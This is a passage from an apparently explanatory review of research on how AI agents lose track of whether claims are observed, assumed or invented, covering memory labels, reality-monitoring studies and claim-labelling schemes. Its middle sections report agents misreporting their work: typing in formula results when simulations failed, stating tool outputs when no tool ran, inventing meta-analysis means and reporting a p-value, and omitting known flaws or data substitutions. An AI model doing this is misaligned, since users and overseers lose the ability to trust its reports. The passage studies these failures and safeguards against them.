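The difference was small when the model had more room, so fields matter most in a crowded memory. An earlier run with only ten claims, all about office work, found no clear difference on either model, which shows how much such results can depend on a few examples. The same model wrote and judged each memory. Kwon checked 50 of the judgments by hand and agreed with 86%, but a reader who didn't know the hypothesis would have been a better check.

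Fields differ from brackets in several ways, so Kwon ran an ablation, changing one feature at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the status survived.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Removing the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Using full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Putting the status on its own lines, without brackets | +6.1 | +2.5 |
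| Making the note longer | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels were the only change that clearly helped both models. Length helped neither. It appeared to hurt Sonnet, but this is doubtful because Kwon's word-list program scored the effect as a gain. Full sentences helped Haiku the most but made almost no difference for Sonnet, so testing only one model would have led to confident advice that was wrong for the other.

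Notes that gave the source and certainty in full sentences did about as well overall as notes that recorded them in fields. The main advantage of fields is that ordinary software can check that they are filled in. It can't check whether the entries are right, and labelling a rumour "asserted" would be worse than leaving the field blank.

The schema works badly when sources disagree. In one example, the sales team says the Helsinki office owns a client relationship, but the account plan lists Berlin. With only one SOURCE field, the writer has to fit both sources into one phrase, and the fields lose most of their advantage over brackets. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst had conflicting sources. The obvious fix is to allow several sources, though Kwon hasn't tested it. The benchmark *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests whether an agent notices such a conflict,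 keeps both versions and asks for what is missing.

The experiment also tested a modified version of Kwon's published schema. It left out the date field and recorded certainty as free text, such as "reported, not confirmed against records", instead of using the four fixed values. The full schema has been tested only in a pilot with ten notes, in which the number that kept their status rose from three to seven.

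None of the four values fits a thought experiment. An agent could store Hamilton's drone story as "unverified", but this would suggest someone might still verify it. The SOURCE field could hold the words "thought experiment", but the schema doesn't require the writer to include them.

### A label that survives and a label that is used

Kwon's first and third papers measured different things, which is why one could find that a tag often failed to change what agents did while the other recommends labels. *Explicit, Not Longer* tested whether a reader could still find a claim's status after compression, and no agent acted on the result. The wording tests in *Manufactured Confidence* put the claim straight into the prompt, without storing it first, and recorded the agent's decision. A label can therefore survive storage and still have no effect on what the agent does. Sonnet, for example, noted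 that Alice's clearance was unconfirmed but opened the file anyway.

Zhan and colleagues measured the second step more thoroughly. They gave seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it, such as filling in the user's home city. The user had stated the claim in half the cases, so the model should use it. In the other half, it came from an unconfirmed source, so the model should ask first.

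| What the agent saw | Acted on an unconfirmed claim | Acted on a confirmed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a label and a rule | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source, a label and a rule | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Preserving the source in the sentence helped only a little. The agents improved much more when the prompt also labelled the claim and gave a rule for what they could do with each kind of memory. Unlike Kwon's instruction to distrust the memory, this rule didn't stop the agents from using good information. Nobody tested the labels without the rule, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The rule probably accounts for much of the improvement, because Qwen3.5-27B likewise took little account of a source's record in the earlier reading experiments until it had a rule for weighing it. However, GPT-5.4 mini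 still acted on 33% of the unconfirmed claims when it saw a label but no source in the text.

Models also differ in how they respond to subtler cues, such as verb form. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) studied statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs of such statements and their simple-present equivalents, models stored the first as "works at" and left the second unchanged. The reverse never happened. The researchers also tested how models act on notes in each form. GLM-5.2 acted without checking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, Kimi K2.6 showed the opposite, and several models showed no difference.

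These two teams worked separately from Kwon and used newer models, which makes the general pattern more credible than Kwon's small tests alone did. But all three relied mainly on invented examples, so their percentages don't measure how often deployed agents make these mistakes.

A label can survive in memory without the agent using it, so a developer needs to test for both survival and use. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) scores them separately, recording whether a memory was accurate and whether it influenced what the agent did. If a developer tested only the final action, they couldn't tell whether a label had been lost or ignored, and so wouldn't know whether to improve how the agent writes memories or add a rule about how it should act on the label.

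Neither remedy helps if the label is false, as with the forged "system of record". Kwon recommends against relying on a single memory for decisions that matter. When three of the models could also check a staff directory, they made no wrongful grants and no needless escalations, even though the memory still described Alice as an admin. The directory in this test was always right, but a real one might not be.

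## How models confuse what they produced with what they observed

An agent's notes and reports contain both claims it received from outside and claims it came up with itself, such as guesses, predictions and test values. If it loses track of which is which, it can report a guess as an observation. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart "reality monitoring". People use it to work out whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it. Two experiments in 2026 adapted the idea to AI models.

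### Given words and generated words

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used pairs of related words. In half the trials, a model received both words and repeated the second. In the other half, it received only the first and had to generate a second. In both cases, it then had to label the second word as given or its own and rate its confidence. The six open models were four versions of Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

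When the question came straight after the word, all six models recognised their own words every time. That score alone doesn't show that they could tell their own words from given ones, because a model that claimed every word as its own would also get it. When the researchers spread the steps over several messages, Gemma 3 12B recognised only 48% of the given words and claimed the rest as its own.

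Some errors on given words began when a model wrote down a different word from the one it had received. If the model then called that word its own, it was arguably right. Gemma 3 12B wrote down a different word in 63% of trials when it had to complete all the steps in one message.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about them. Without feedback, they answered "given" for 76% of the given words but also for 62% of the words they had produced themselves, a difference of only about 15 percentage points. One version of Gemma 3 27B answered "given" for all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs.

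A measure called d′ separates this kind of bias from a real ability to tell the sources apart:

d′ = z(share of given words called given) − z(share of own words called given)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that can't tell the sources apart scores 0, even if it favors one answer, and one that gets 84% of each kind right scores about 2. Most of the models scored close to 0 without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception, scoring 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

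The models tended to mistake their own words for the user's, which is more harmful than the reverse error. A model that does this treats something it made up as a claim the user reported, and may later repeat it with "as you said". People doing similar tasks also tend to remember imagined words as ones they saw, though their overall accuracy is well above chance.

Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought average accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word, but the effect varied by model. Gemma 3 12B began systematically calling given words its own and its own words given. Llama 3.3 became more accurate after 10 pairs, but it also became more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

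A model has an advantage over a person here, because the transcript shows who wrote what. A word the user supplied appears in the user's message and again in the model's reply, while a word the model came up with appears first in its reply. The models therefore failed to use a record that should have been available to them. Some may not have been able to see all of it, because the study left the amount of text each model could process at the software's default setting. The researchers also tested only single words, and models might do better or worse at tracking where a search result or a table of data came from.

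### Seen objects and planted concepts

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They planted a concept such as "airplane" by adding its direction to the model's hidden states, much as Lepori and colleagues did with the direction for impossible events. The change to each hidden state h was

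h → h + α‖h‖v

where v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. A strength α of 0.2 adds something a fifth as long as the hidden state itself. The prompt explained that an experimenter might have injected a thought, then asked the model what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was.

With a plain grey image and a concept planted at a strength of 0.2, Gemma-3-27B correctly reported the concept as a thought rather than something it saw in 35% of trials. It reported a thought in 3 of 972 trials in which the researchers hadn't planted a concept. The other five models succeeded in at most 10% of trials.

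Even Gemma often got the source wrong. It reported the planted concept as a visible object in 23% of trials with the grey image, and in 51% when the researchers doubled the strength. When the image showed a real object, Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. With a reworded prompt, it also made the opposite mistake, reporting an injected thought for 93% of the pictures when nothing had been injected. For example, it named "temptation" when shown an apple.

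The researchers also asked for ordinary captions, without mentioning thoughts. In the worst case, 87% of the captions included a planted object that wasn't in the photograph. This shows that a model can describe something from its own internal state as if it had seen it, and that asking the model where a description came from is unreliable. It doesn't show how often or why models describe absent objects in normal use, when nobody plants concepts in them.

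### When a run fails

Each number in the report of an agent that runs code could come from a program the agent ran or from the model's prediction of what the program would have produced, and the two look identical on the page.

Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, asked agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 published physics papers. The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%, and none fully reproduced a paper. In several tasks, the agents followed the same path to a false result:

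1. The agent writes plausible simulation code, but the code crashes, runs too slowly or never settles on an answer.
2. Instead of finding the cause, the agent fills the output files using a simplified formula, fixed values or a curve it fitted by hand.
3. The files have the right format, so anyone who looks only at them sees a finished job.

One task required DMRG, a method physicists use to simulate systems of many quantum particles. The agent wrote what looked like a complete simulation, but the scripts that produced the figures never used it. They calculated the curves from an exponential decay formula, with decay rates the agent had typed in. Several of the figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

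The task instructions explicitly forbade typed-in results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from their instructions during long jobs. This is plausible but hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that the agent had to hand in files and had no working simulation to produce the results.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 models simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs ended with the model reporting a tool's result when no tool had run. These are minimum figures, because the rule for detecting such reports missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge found.

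This happened largely because of the harness, the software that passes a model's requests to its tools. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model used no tool, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message. The harness accepted the final answer and stopped, so the request never went through. A model asked about the weather in Mumbai might write a request for the temperature and immediately continue with "It is 31 degrees", because text like that usually follows such a request. The user reads this prediction of the tool's output as a measurement.

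The rates therefore describe a model in a particular harness. Qwen2.5-14B used tools in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% when it could use its built-in format for tool requests. Most of the models are also old. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the worst, used no tool in 94% of the ordinary runs that Gurram could check.

Such answers can fool people too. Three annotators judged a sample of runs from a short description of each task, without knowing the correct values. In eight of the 85 runs that Gurram could check, at least two annotators accepted a plausible answer even though no tool had run.

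*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of research agents, found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. A result can be invalid without being invented, so the figure doesn't show how often agents made up data.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted invented results separately in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran eight systems on 100 research tasks each and had an AI judge compare each report with the agent's code, data and logs. The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max, which suggests that stronger models invent far fewer results.

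All eight systems made unsupported claims about equally often. Overall, 60.5% of runs contained a claim that the judge couldn't trace to any code the agent had run. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but the researchers didn't report its accuracy for each type of failure, so the 60.5% figure is approximate.

### A meta-analysis with missing numbers

In one of these runs, an assumption became a finding. The agent, which used MiniMax-M3, was writing a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) of trials that compared weight gain at different doses.

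1. The agent asked a web-reading tool for the numbers in one study. The tool replied that they were in tables stored as images, which it couldn't read, and added, "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers."
2. The agent wrote a script that supplied numbers anyway. A comment in it says "we reconstruct BWG means assuming a control baseline WG of ~2800g", where BWG stands for body weight gain. The script combined assumed baselines like this one with fragments of the study's text to give each group an average.
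3. The script turned the averages into effect sizes and pooled them with those from other studies.
4. The agent reported that the effect was "significantly negative at 15% (g=-2.55, p=0.047)".

The g in that sentence is Hedges' g, a standard measure of effect size:

g = J × (treated mean − control mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. The formula gives an answer whether the study reported the means or the agent guessed them. Suppose a study reports only that the treated animals gained "slightly less", and the standard deviation is 100 grams. If the agent takes "slightly" to mean 5% of 2,800 grams, the difference is 140 grams and g is about −1.4. At 2%, g is about −0.6. The confidence interval around either value reflects chance variation between animals but not the agent's choice of percentage, which matters more here.

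Each step made the claim look better supported. The baseline was a supposition. The averages looked like reported data, and the p-value looked like a conclusion from observations. An accurate version of the agent's sentence would be:

> We couldn't obtain the average weight gain for some groups, so we estimated it from the study's text and an assumed baseline. Including these estimates, the pooled effect at the 15% dose is g = −2.55. We calculated the p-value of 0.047 as if our estimates were measurements, so it doesn't show that the effect is significant.

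It would be better still to repeat the analysis without the estimated groups and make that the main result. If too few trials remained, the finding would be that there isn't enough available data to answer the question.

Fei and colleagues call this a borderline case of invention. Some of the numbers were real, and the agent openly called the step a "reconstruction" while working. Its script distinguished assumptions from observations, but its conclusion left that distinction out. The agent's own files contained everything it needed to write the accurate version, so it's hard to argue that it had confused the two.

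The same thing happened more visibly in a run about forecasting the energy demand of buildings. The agent reported that a simple model's error was 22.4% lower than a neural network's, although the network had barely learned anything. When it reviewed its own work, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract.

In 82.5% of all runs, according to the judge, the agent identified a serious flaw and delivered the work without fixing it. An agent can flag a number as doubtful and still present it as a result elsewhere. Much misreporting therefore isn't a failure of reality monitoring, at least not in the sense that the word-pair experiment tests.

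Fei and colleagues attribute such failures to the models themselves because the same patterns appeared in all eight systems. But six of the eight used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness. The harness made a large difference in Gurram's experiment, so it could be part of the problem here too.

### Four kinds of misreported result

People often call all of these failures fabrication, but they need different corrections. The table separates four kinds.

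| What the agent did | Example | What the report should have said |
|---|---|---|
| Presented a real simulation as a measurement | A test on artificial data became a finding about biology | The data were artificial |
| Made up values in place of a run | Random numbers stood in for a climate model's output | The download failed, so there is no result |
| Gave an estimate without its assumptions | A drought rate appeared without the limits of the models behind it | Three models, one run each, no correction for bias |
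| Attached a real number to the wrong experiment | A paper gave 0.1000 as a result that its files don't support | The number from the right experiment |

In another of Fei and colleagues' runs, the agent rebuilt a program that estimates the time on the body's internal clock from gene activity, and tested it on artificial waves. The program answered about 11.5 hours for every input, and was exactly as accurate as guessing. It was almost certainly broken, but the agent concluded that the method exploits special features of "biological expression data", which the agent hadn't used. A search for invented numbers would find nothing wrong, because the program really did produce these results.

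*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the climate examples. It catalogues 28 incidents in four AI systems that the team had built for Earth science. When a download failed, agents sometimes generated random numbers and stored them in variables named as if they held model output. In another session, the system received an empty data table and still wrote a fluent answer.

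The catalogue also contains a subtler case of treating a simulation as an observation. To measure future climate change, a system subtracted a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a model, from a model's projection. It interpreted the whole difference as climate change. But if a model always runs a degree too warm, the difference includes that extra degree. The standard method subtracts the same model's simulation of the past, so most of the model's constant error cancels out. Both datasets were correct, and the files didn't record that they were different kinds of claim.

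The system printed the drought rate, 0.30 events per year, to three decimal places. The rate was the same under two different emission scenarios, which suggests it was mostly noise. A reviewer wanted every projected number in the report to carry the note "n=3, single-member, box-mean, no bias correction". A general reader wouldn't understand this note, but a climate scientist would immediately see how little to rely on the number.

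Stating an assumption isn't always enough to show where a number came from. One agent in Fei and colleagues' study reported that removing half the connections from a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules, noting that this assumed the hardware would skip the missing connections. The agent's own data file listed 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. The agent had halved the number while writing the report. A reader who saw the assumption would still think a calculation had produced the 596.

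The meta-analysis falls between making up values and omitting assumptions. If the agent had explained where the averages came from, they would have been estimates, possibly poor ones. Without that explanation, readers can't tell them from data.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Misattributed numbers may be the most common of the four kinds in papers written by agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. To find out why the others failed, the researchers checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For instance, a paper might report a standard deviation as an average.

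The true share could be lower. An agent's files can contain thousands of numbers, so an invented number may match one of them by accident. The 0.1000 in the table matched 24 entries, and the closest was a configuration setting. The researchers classified a number as misattributed if it appeared only in the wrong places, so that category would include invented numbers that matched by accident. On the other hand, some numbers that appeared nowhere in the files may have been real results that the agent never saved.

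Simply searching an agent's files for each number accepted 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. For example, one paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". To rule out coincidence, the program repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certifies the original number only if the words match well enough and none of the ten other searches produces an equally good match.

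Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. However, the program certified only about a quarter of the results it checked, and most of the rest were traceable too. An editor could use the program to decide which numbers to check by hand, but shouldn't treat an uncertified number as wrong.

### Obstacles left out of the report

An agent can also mislead without stating a false number. In one incident that Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogued, a software change broke a system's literature search. The system reported "no relevant documents found", as if the search had worked, and answered without the literature. In another, a system had chosen ten climate models for a regional study, three of them because they were detailed enough to represent the region's terrain. In a later session, it replaced those three with coarser versions but still presented the result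 as coming from the ten selected models. It did not disclose this change, although it listed smaller substitutions in footnotes.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare sales in two regions, and the file for one of them is missing. If the agent writes "I've completed the comparison" and uses last year's figures for that region, the manager has no reason to ask where they came from. One sentence about the missing file would give the manager a reason to ask. In PRBench, a note that the simulation did not converge would have warned readers about the curves that followed.

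### Safeguards in use

During early development, systems built by Kuznetsov and colleagues published made-up climate averages and lookup tables with high confidence, citing real but unrelated datasets. The team then banned synthetic fallbacks, the stand-in values that software uses when it can't get real data. A tool that can't reach its source must now return a low-confidence failure that names what is missing.

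Other rules cover the agent's code and text. A program inspects the code before it runs and blocks any code that presents random numbers as model output. The researchers say this rule has caught real cases. If a question needs daily data and only monthly averages exist, the system records the answer as "unavailable", because a later reader could take a blank to mean that there was no effect. The system also checks every reference against the sources the agent retrieved. This check was added after an audit found that 7 of 21 cited papers had never appeared in the agent's search results.

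These rules don't depend on the agent remembering them, unlike PRBench's instruction against typed-in results. But a check for suspicious variable names will miss an agent that chooses other names, and scientists often have good reasons to generate artificial data, such as testing a program. The catalogue describes incidents and gives no rates from before and after the changes, so we can't tell how much the rules helped.

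Gurram's results show that a safeguard that sounds sensible can mostly block correct answers. One rule made the system withhold any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o mini, only 24% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall. The rule had been counting the numbers in numbered lists and the parts of dates. Even without these bugs, it would allow an answer that attached a number that a tool had returned to the wrong experiment.

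Changing the harness looks like a more promising way to address answers that a model gives before a tool has run. If the harness ran each requested tool before accepting a final answer, the model would at least have the real result when it wrote its reply.

Fei and colleagues suggest that when an agent has found a flaw in its own work, the system should block the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. In the energy forecasting run, this would have meant fixing the neural network or removing the 22.4% from the abstract. They haven't tested the idea, and it could encourage agents to review their own work less critically.

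## Ways to label claims

Software can enforce rules about simulated or estimated results only if those results are labeled. The label can be part of the sentence that states the result, a tag beside it, a field in a stored record or a link to a log of what the software did.

| Form | Who assigns it | What it can express | Cost to the reader | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, such as "in the simulator" | The writer, human or model | Anything | A few extra words | A rewrite drops it, or a model adds it out of habit |
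| Inline tag, such as [INT] | The model, or a program that checks the model's text | One of a few fixed statuses | Learning the codes | A wrong tag looks as official as a right one |
| Structured field | Whoever fills in the record | Several things at once, such as source and certainty | Nothing until someone displays it | The entry is wrong, or no permitted value fits |
| Link to logged evidence | The software running the agent | That an event happened and what it returned | Opening the link and judging the evidence | The evidence is real but doesn't support the sentence |

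### Wording

Ordinary wording is the most flexible marker, and it stays with the claim when someone copies the sentence. But the model that generates the claim also generates this wording, so readers are relying on the model to label its own claims correctly.

A model's own account of how confident it is can mislead readers. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers. Some questions were about real facts and others about inventions, such as a conference talk that never took place. They measured the results with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen fabrication. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, while guessing would give 0.5, so a reader would have done better to trust the less confident answer. Hedging phrases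 were also a weak signal. The strongest current models may do better, and the experiment tested fabricated answers, not phrases like "in the simulator".

Mason and Anand also argue that training can't fix this if the supervisor sees only text. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, the model should answer, and if it doesn't, the model should decline. A plausible answer reads the same in both cases, so a supervisor without the resources to look up the study will reward it equally. Their proof doesn't hold if the supervisor can check the source, which is a reason to let something other than the writer assign the label.

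### Inline tags in INDRA

INDRA is a tool for questioning a language model about the internal documents of tobacco, chemical and fossil fuel companies. Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, describe how it works. The user selects documents from archives that include a collection of some 150 million pages, and the model receives the text of those documents with no access to the web. It must support each factual claim with a document's ID or flag it as background knowledge. Three tags mark sentences that go beyond the documents:

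- [DK], for domain knowledge, marks background knowledge from the model's training.
- [INT], for interpretation, marks an inference that goes beyond a literal reading.
- [PS], for perspective shift, marks text written from a viewpoint the user requested, such as that of an oil executive or an endangered coral reef.

The following sentences are invented, as is the memo they discuss. The first needs no tag because it quotes the memo.

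> The manager asked the laboratory to "destroy the mouse results" (memo 12).
>
> The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. [DK]
>
> The manager probably feared that a court would see the results. [INT]
>
> We had shareholders to think of, and mice don't buy cigarettes. [PS]

Without its tag, the last sentence could pass for a quotation from the company. INDRA tags every sentence written from a requested perspective, so if someone copies a single sentence with its tag, readers can still tell that it was written that way.

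A conventional program, with no language model in it, looks for each claim in the loaded documents and adds [DK] to those it can't find. Akselrad and Proctor describe no such check for [INT] and [PS], so the model presumably assigns those labels itself.

The program can determine whether the loaded documents contain a claim, but not where the model got it, so the "domain knowledge" tag, [DK], is narrower than its name suggests. If the model states a fact it learned in training and memo 12 also contains that fact, the sentence gets no tag. In early work, the model recalled the ID of a real 1971 letter that the user hadn't loaded, and the sentence got a [DK]. The warning was right because models are more likely to misquote from memory than from text they have been given.

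In tests, INDRA fabricated none of 3,643 quotations and credited real ones to the wrong document at most 0.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same documents without INDRA's safeguards, misattributed them 5.1% of the time with a light load and 9.2% with a heavy one. A program can compare a quotation with its source almost letter by letter, but deciding where literal reading ends and interpretation begins takes judgement. These figures don't measure how often the tags are right.

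The most serious gap is in untagged sentences. Tobacco companies knew by the 1970s that courts might read their files, and wrote some of them with that in mind. INDRA may take a memo's statement that "smoking is an adult custom only" at face value. In one session it concluded from Exxon's employee magazines that the company had taken climate change seriously, although Exxon was campaigning against the scientific consensus. Akselrad and Proctor call this the gullibility problem. Such claims are in the documents, so tagging them [DK] would be wrong, but readers still need to know that they are only what the company said. INDRA has no tag for this, or for a simulation or thought experiment described in a memo.

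### Rules for changing a status

An inline tag informs a reader, but a structured field can also restrict what software does with a claim. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, propose a mathematical design for systems that store facts as links between things and retrieve them for a language model. Every fact belongs to one of three strata:

- Base facts have direct support from a source that the system has admitted.
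- Derived facts follow from base facts by declared rules, and each carries a proof.
- Hypotheses are everything else, including whatever a language model proposes.

A hypothesis here is a guess about the actual world, not a supposition.

Suppose the base facts are "Pump 3 feeds Tank A" and "Tank A supplies Northside". One rule states that if a pump feeds a tank and the tank supplies a district, the pump serves the district. The software applies its rules repeatedly:

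E ⊆ T(E) ⊆ T(T(E)) ⊆ …

E is the set of base facts, and T adds every conclusion that one application of a rule allows. With finitely many pumps, tanks and districts, applying T repeatedly eventually adds nothing new. "Pump 3 serves Northside" is now a derived fact. If a model suggests that Pump 3 also serves Southside because that pump resembles one that does, the claim is a hypothesis. Only new evidence or a valid derivation can promote it to a fact, not a similarity score or a language model's assertion.

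The system also keeps an algebraic record of each derivation. If x₁ and x₂ stand for the two base facts, the record is x₁x₂, because the conclusion needs both. If the pump also reaches Northside through Tank B, the record becomes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where x₃ and x₄ are the facts for that second route. Someone who later finds that Pump 3 doesn't feed Tank A can remove the term containing x₁ and see that the conclusion still follows from x₃ and x₄.

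Wang and Wu prove that the standard for certifying a fact stays the same even if every learned component is replaced. The design is weakest where base facts enter, since a language model usually extracts them from text. Wang and Wu distinguish whether a passage makes a claim from whether a model extracts that claim from it, and they require an independent check of the first before a fact enters the base. Even a perfect check would admit "the pump failed" from a planning scenario, because the passage does contain those words. The design needs another field to record whether the passage describes a hypothetical, simulated or observed event.

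The Knowledge Layer Model, a proposed standard for records of AI answers, uses labels differently, to grade how well supported an answer is. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) gives rules for turning several scores into one label. The software tries the rules in order and stops at the first match.

| Order | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
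| 2 | Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| 3 | Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| 4 | Stable | Grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence 0.60, coherence 0.72 and attribution 0.65 |
| 5 | Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 with declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
| 6 | Uncertain | Nothing above matches |

Because the software checks the conditions in order, it labels an answer with excellent but old evidence "outdated", even if the other scores would make it "stable". It skips any condition that needs a missing score, so an answer of unknown age can still be labelled "stable".

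None of these labels would have shown that the event in the drone story was a thought experiment. On the evening of 1 June 2023, many recent reports agreed with one another, so a system could have given the story high scores and called it "stable". The Air Force's denial might then have changed the label to "contested". "Speculative" wouldn't have helped either, because it means there is almost no evidence, and a thought experiment can be very well documented.

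The standard also requires a status for each score: measured, heuristic, synthesized or unavailable. A missing score must stay missing, with a reason, and not become a zero. This is a good rule, but "measured" can mislead. In the company's own implementation, one score with that status measures how many words an answer shares with its source, not whether the source supports the answer. In a test on 12 claims that the sources didn't address and 64 that they contradicted, it had an AUC of 0.008, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards, probably because a passage that contradicts a claim tends to repeat most of its words. Ozturk and Aydiner, who are both affiliated with the company, report this failure themselves, but they haven't yet tested whether the labels are consistent.

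### "According to X"

A reported claim contains two claims, one about the source and one about the world. Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, point out that each can be true or false whatever the other is. A knowledge graph is a database of linked facts, and many of its entries have the form "according to X". Their examples cover all four combinations:

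| | Content true | Content false |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution true | According to Vasari, Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa | According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC |
| Attribution false | According to Vasari, Picasso painted Guernica | According to Einstein, the Earth was created in 4004 BC |

Giorgio Vasari, the biographer of Renaissance painters, died three centuries before Picasso was born, so he could not have written that Picasso painted Guernica. A fact-checker who checked only whether Picasso painted Guernica would miss the false attribution.

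"According to" also doesn't show whether the source believed a claim, proved it or merely supposed it. Vitali and Pasqual give these verbs different logical effects. Let r be the set of statements the database accepts as fact, and w the set a source holds. If the source knows them, w is part of r, so its contents count as facts. If the source only believes them, w can contradict r but not itself. If the source is supposing, w contains all of r plus something extra.

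Reasoning within a supposition can therefore use recorded facts, but the supposition doesn't change what is recorded outside it. In one example, Carl supposes that dragons are reptiles. The database already records that dragons are fictional and that Toothless is a dragon. Within Carl's supposition, Toothless is a fictional reptile, while outside it Toothless is only fictional. A hospital's pandemic exercise needs the same behaviour, so that the scenario can include the real ventilators without adding invented patients to the hospital's records.

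The scheme is less suited to suppositions that contradict known facts. A supposition must include every accepted fact and remain consistent, so the scheme doesn't allow "suppose the pump hadn't failed in 2019" if the pump did fail. Vitali and Pasqual call a set of statements that conflicts with the facts "delusional", a term that doesn't suit an engineer's thought experiment. A designer would have to let the supposition override the facts it conflicts with, much as Lewis let a story override the real world.

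Correct labeling also depends on choosing the right verb. If an agent classifies "Hamilton revealed that a drone attacked its operator" as knowledge, the software will record the attack as a fact.

### Logged, inferred and declared records

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sorts records by how they were created. This is the most important division among labels, because a label is only as reliable as whatever assigned it.

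- The software running the agent logs some records as events happen, such as a call to a tool and the value it returned. The survey calls these instrumented.
- A person or model infers others afterwards, for example by judging whether a document supports a sentence.
- The agent declares the rest about itself. A citation it generates belongs here, and so does its stated reasoning.

Declared records are the weakest. An agent can cite a document it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions.

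Logs are much stronger evidence, but only for certain questions. Suppose an agent reads 3.1 metres from a river gauge and writes, "The river is 3.1 metres deep." The log is enough to confirm that the gauge returned 3.1. But this gauge measures the water's height above a fixed mark, not above the riverbed, so the sentence is wrong. The log is an accurate and complete record of the reading and the sentence, but whether one supports the other depends on what they mean.

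More detailed logging wouldn't help, since a record of every word the agent produced would still be a list of events. Different questions need different kinds of evidence:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the gauge return 3.1? | The log |
| Did the 3.1 affect the agent's answer? | Running the agent again with another value |
| Does the 3.1 support the sentence? | A judgement by a person or model |

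Wang and colleagues advise anyone building an agent that will be audited later to log each step but nothing more detailed, and to spend the rest of the budget on reruns and on people who judge support by a fixed standard. More detailed logs also take up more storage and expose more private data.

A system can retrieve a document without passing the relevant part to the model. In one configuration that Ozturk and Aydiner tested, in 118 of 221 cases the software selected text containing the answer but cut out the relevant part before it reached the model. A log entry reading "retrieved document 12" would have been accurate, but an auditor could easily have concluded from it that the model had seen the answer.

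Someone can also alter a log afterwards. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of protection against this in the systems they surveyed. A digital signature would help by showing that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but it doesn't show that the recorded answer is correct.

### A labelled paragraph

The following invented paragraph mixes four kinds of claim without marking any of them:

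> The river at Holm Bridge reached 3.1 metres on Tuesday. On saturated ground, the same rain took it to 4.2 metres. Heavy rain will arrive on Friday night. The flood gate jams, and water enters 200 homes.

A compact scheme can combine wording with a short tag. The wording shows what kind of claim each sentence is, and the tag repeats this and names the record behind it:

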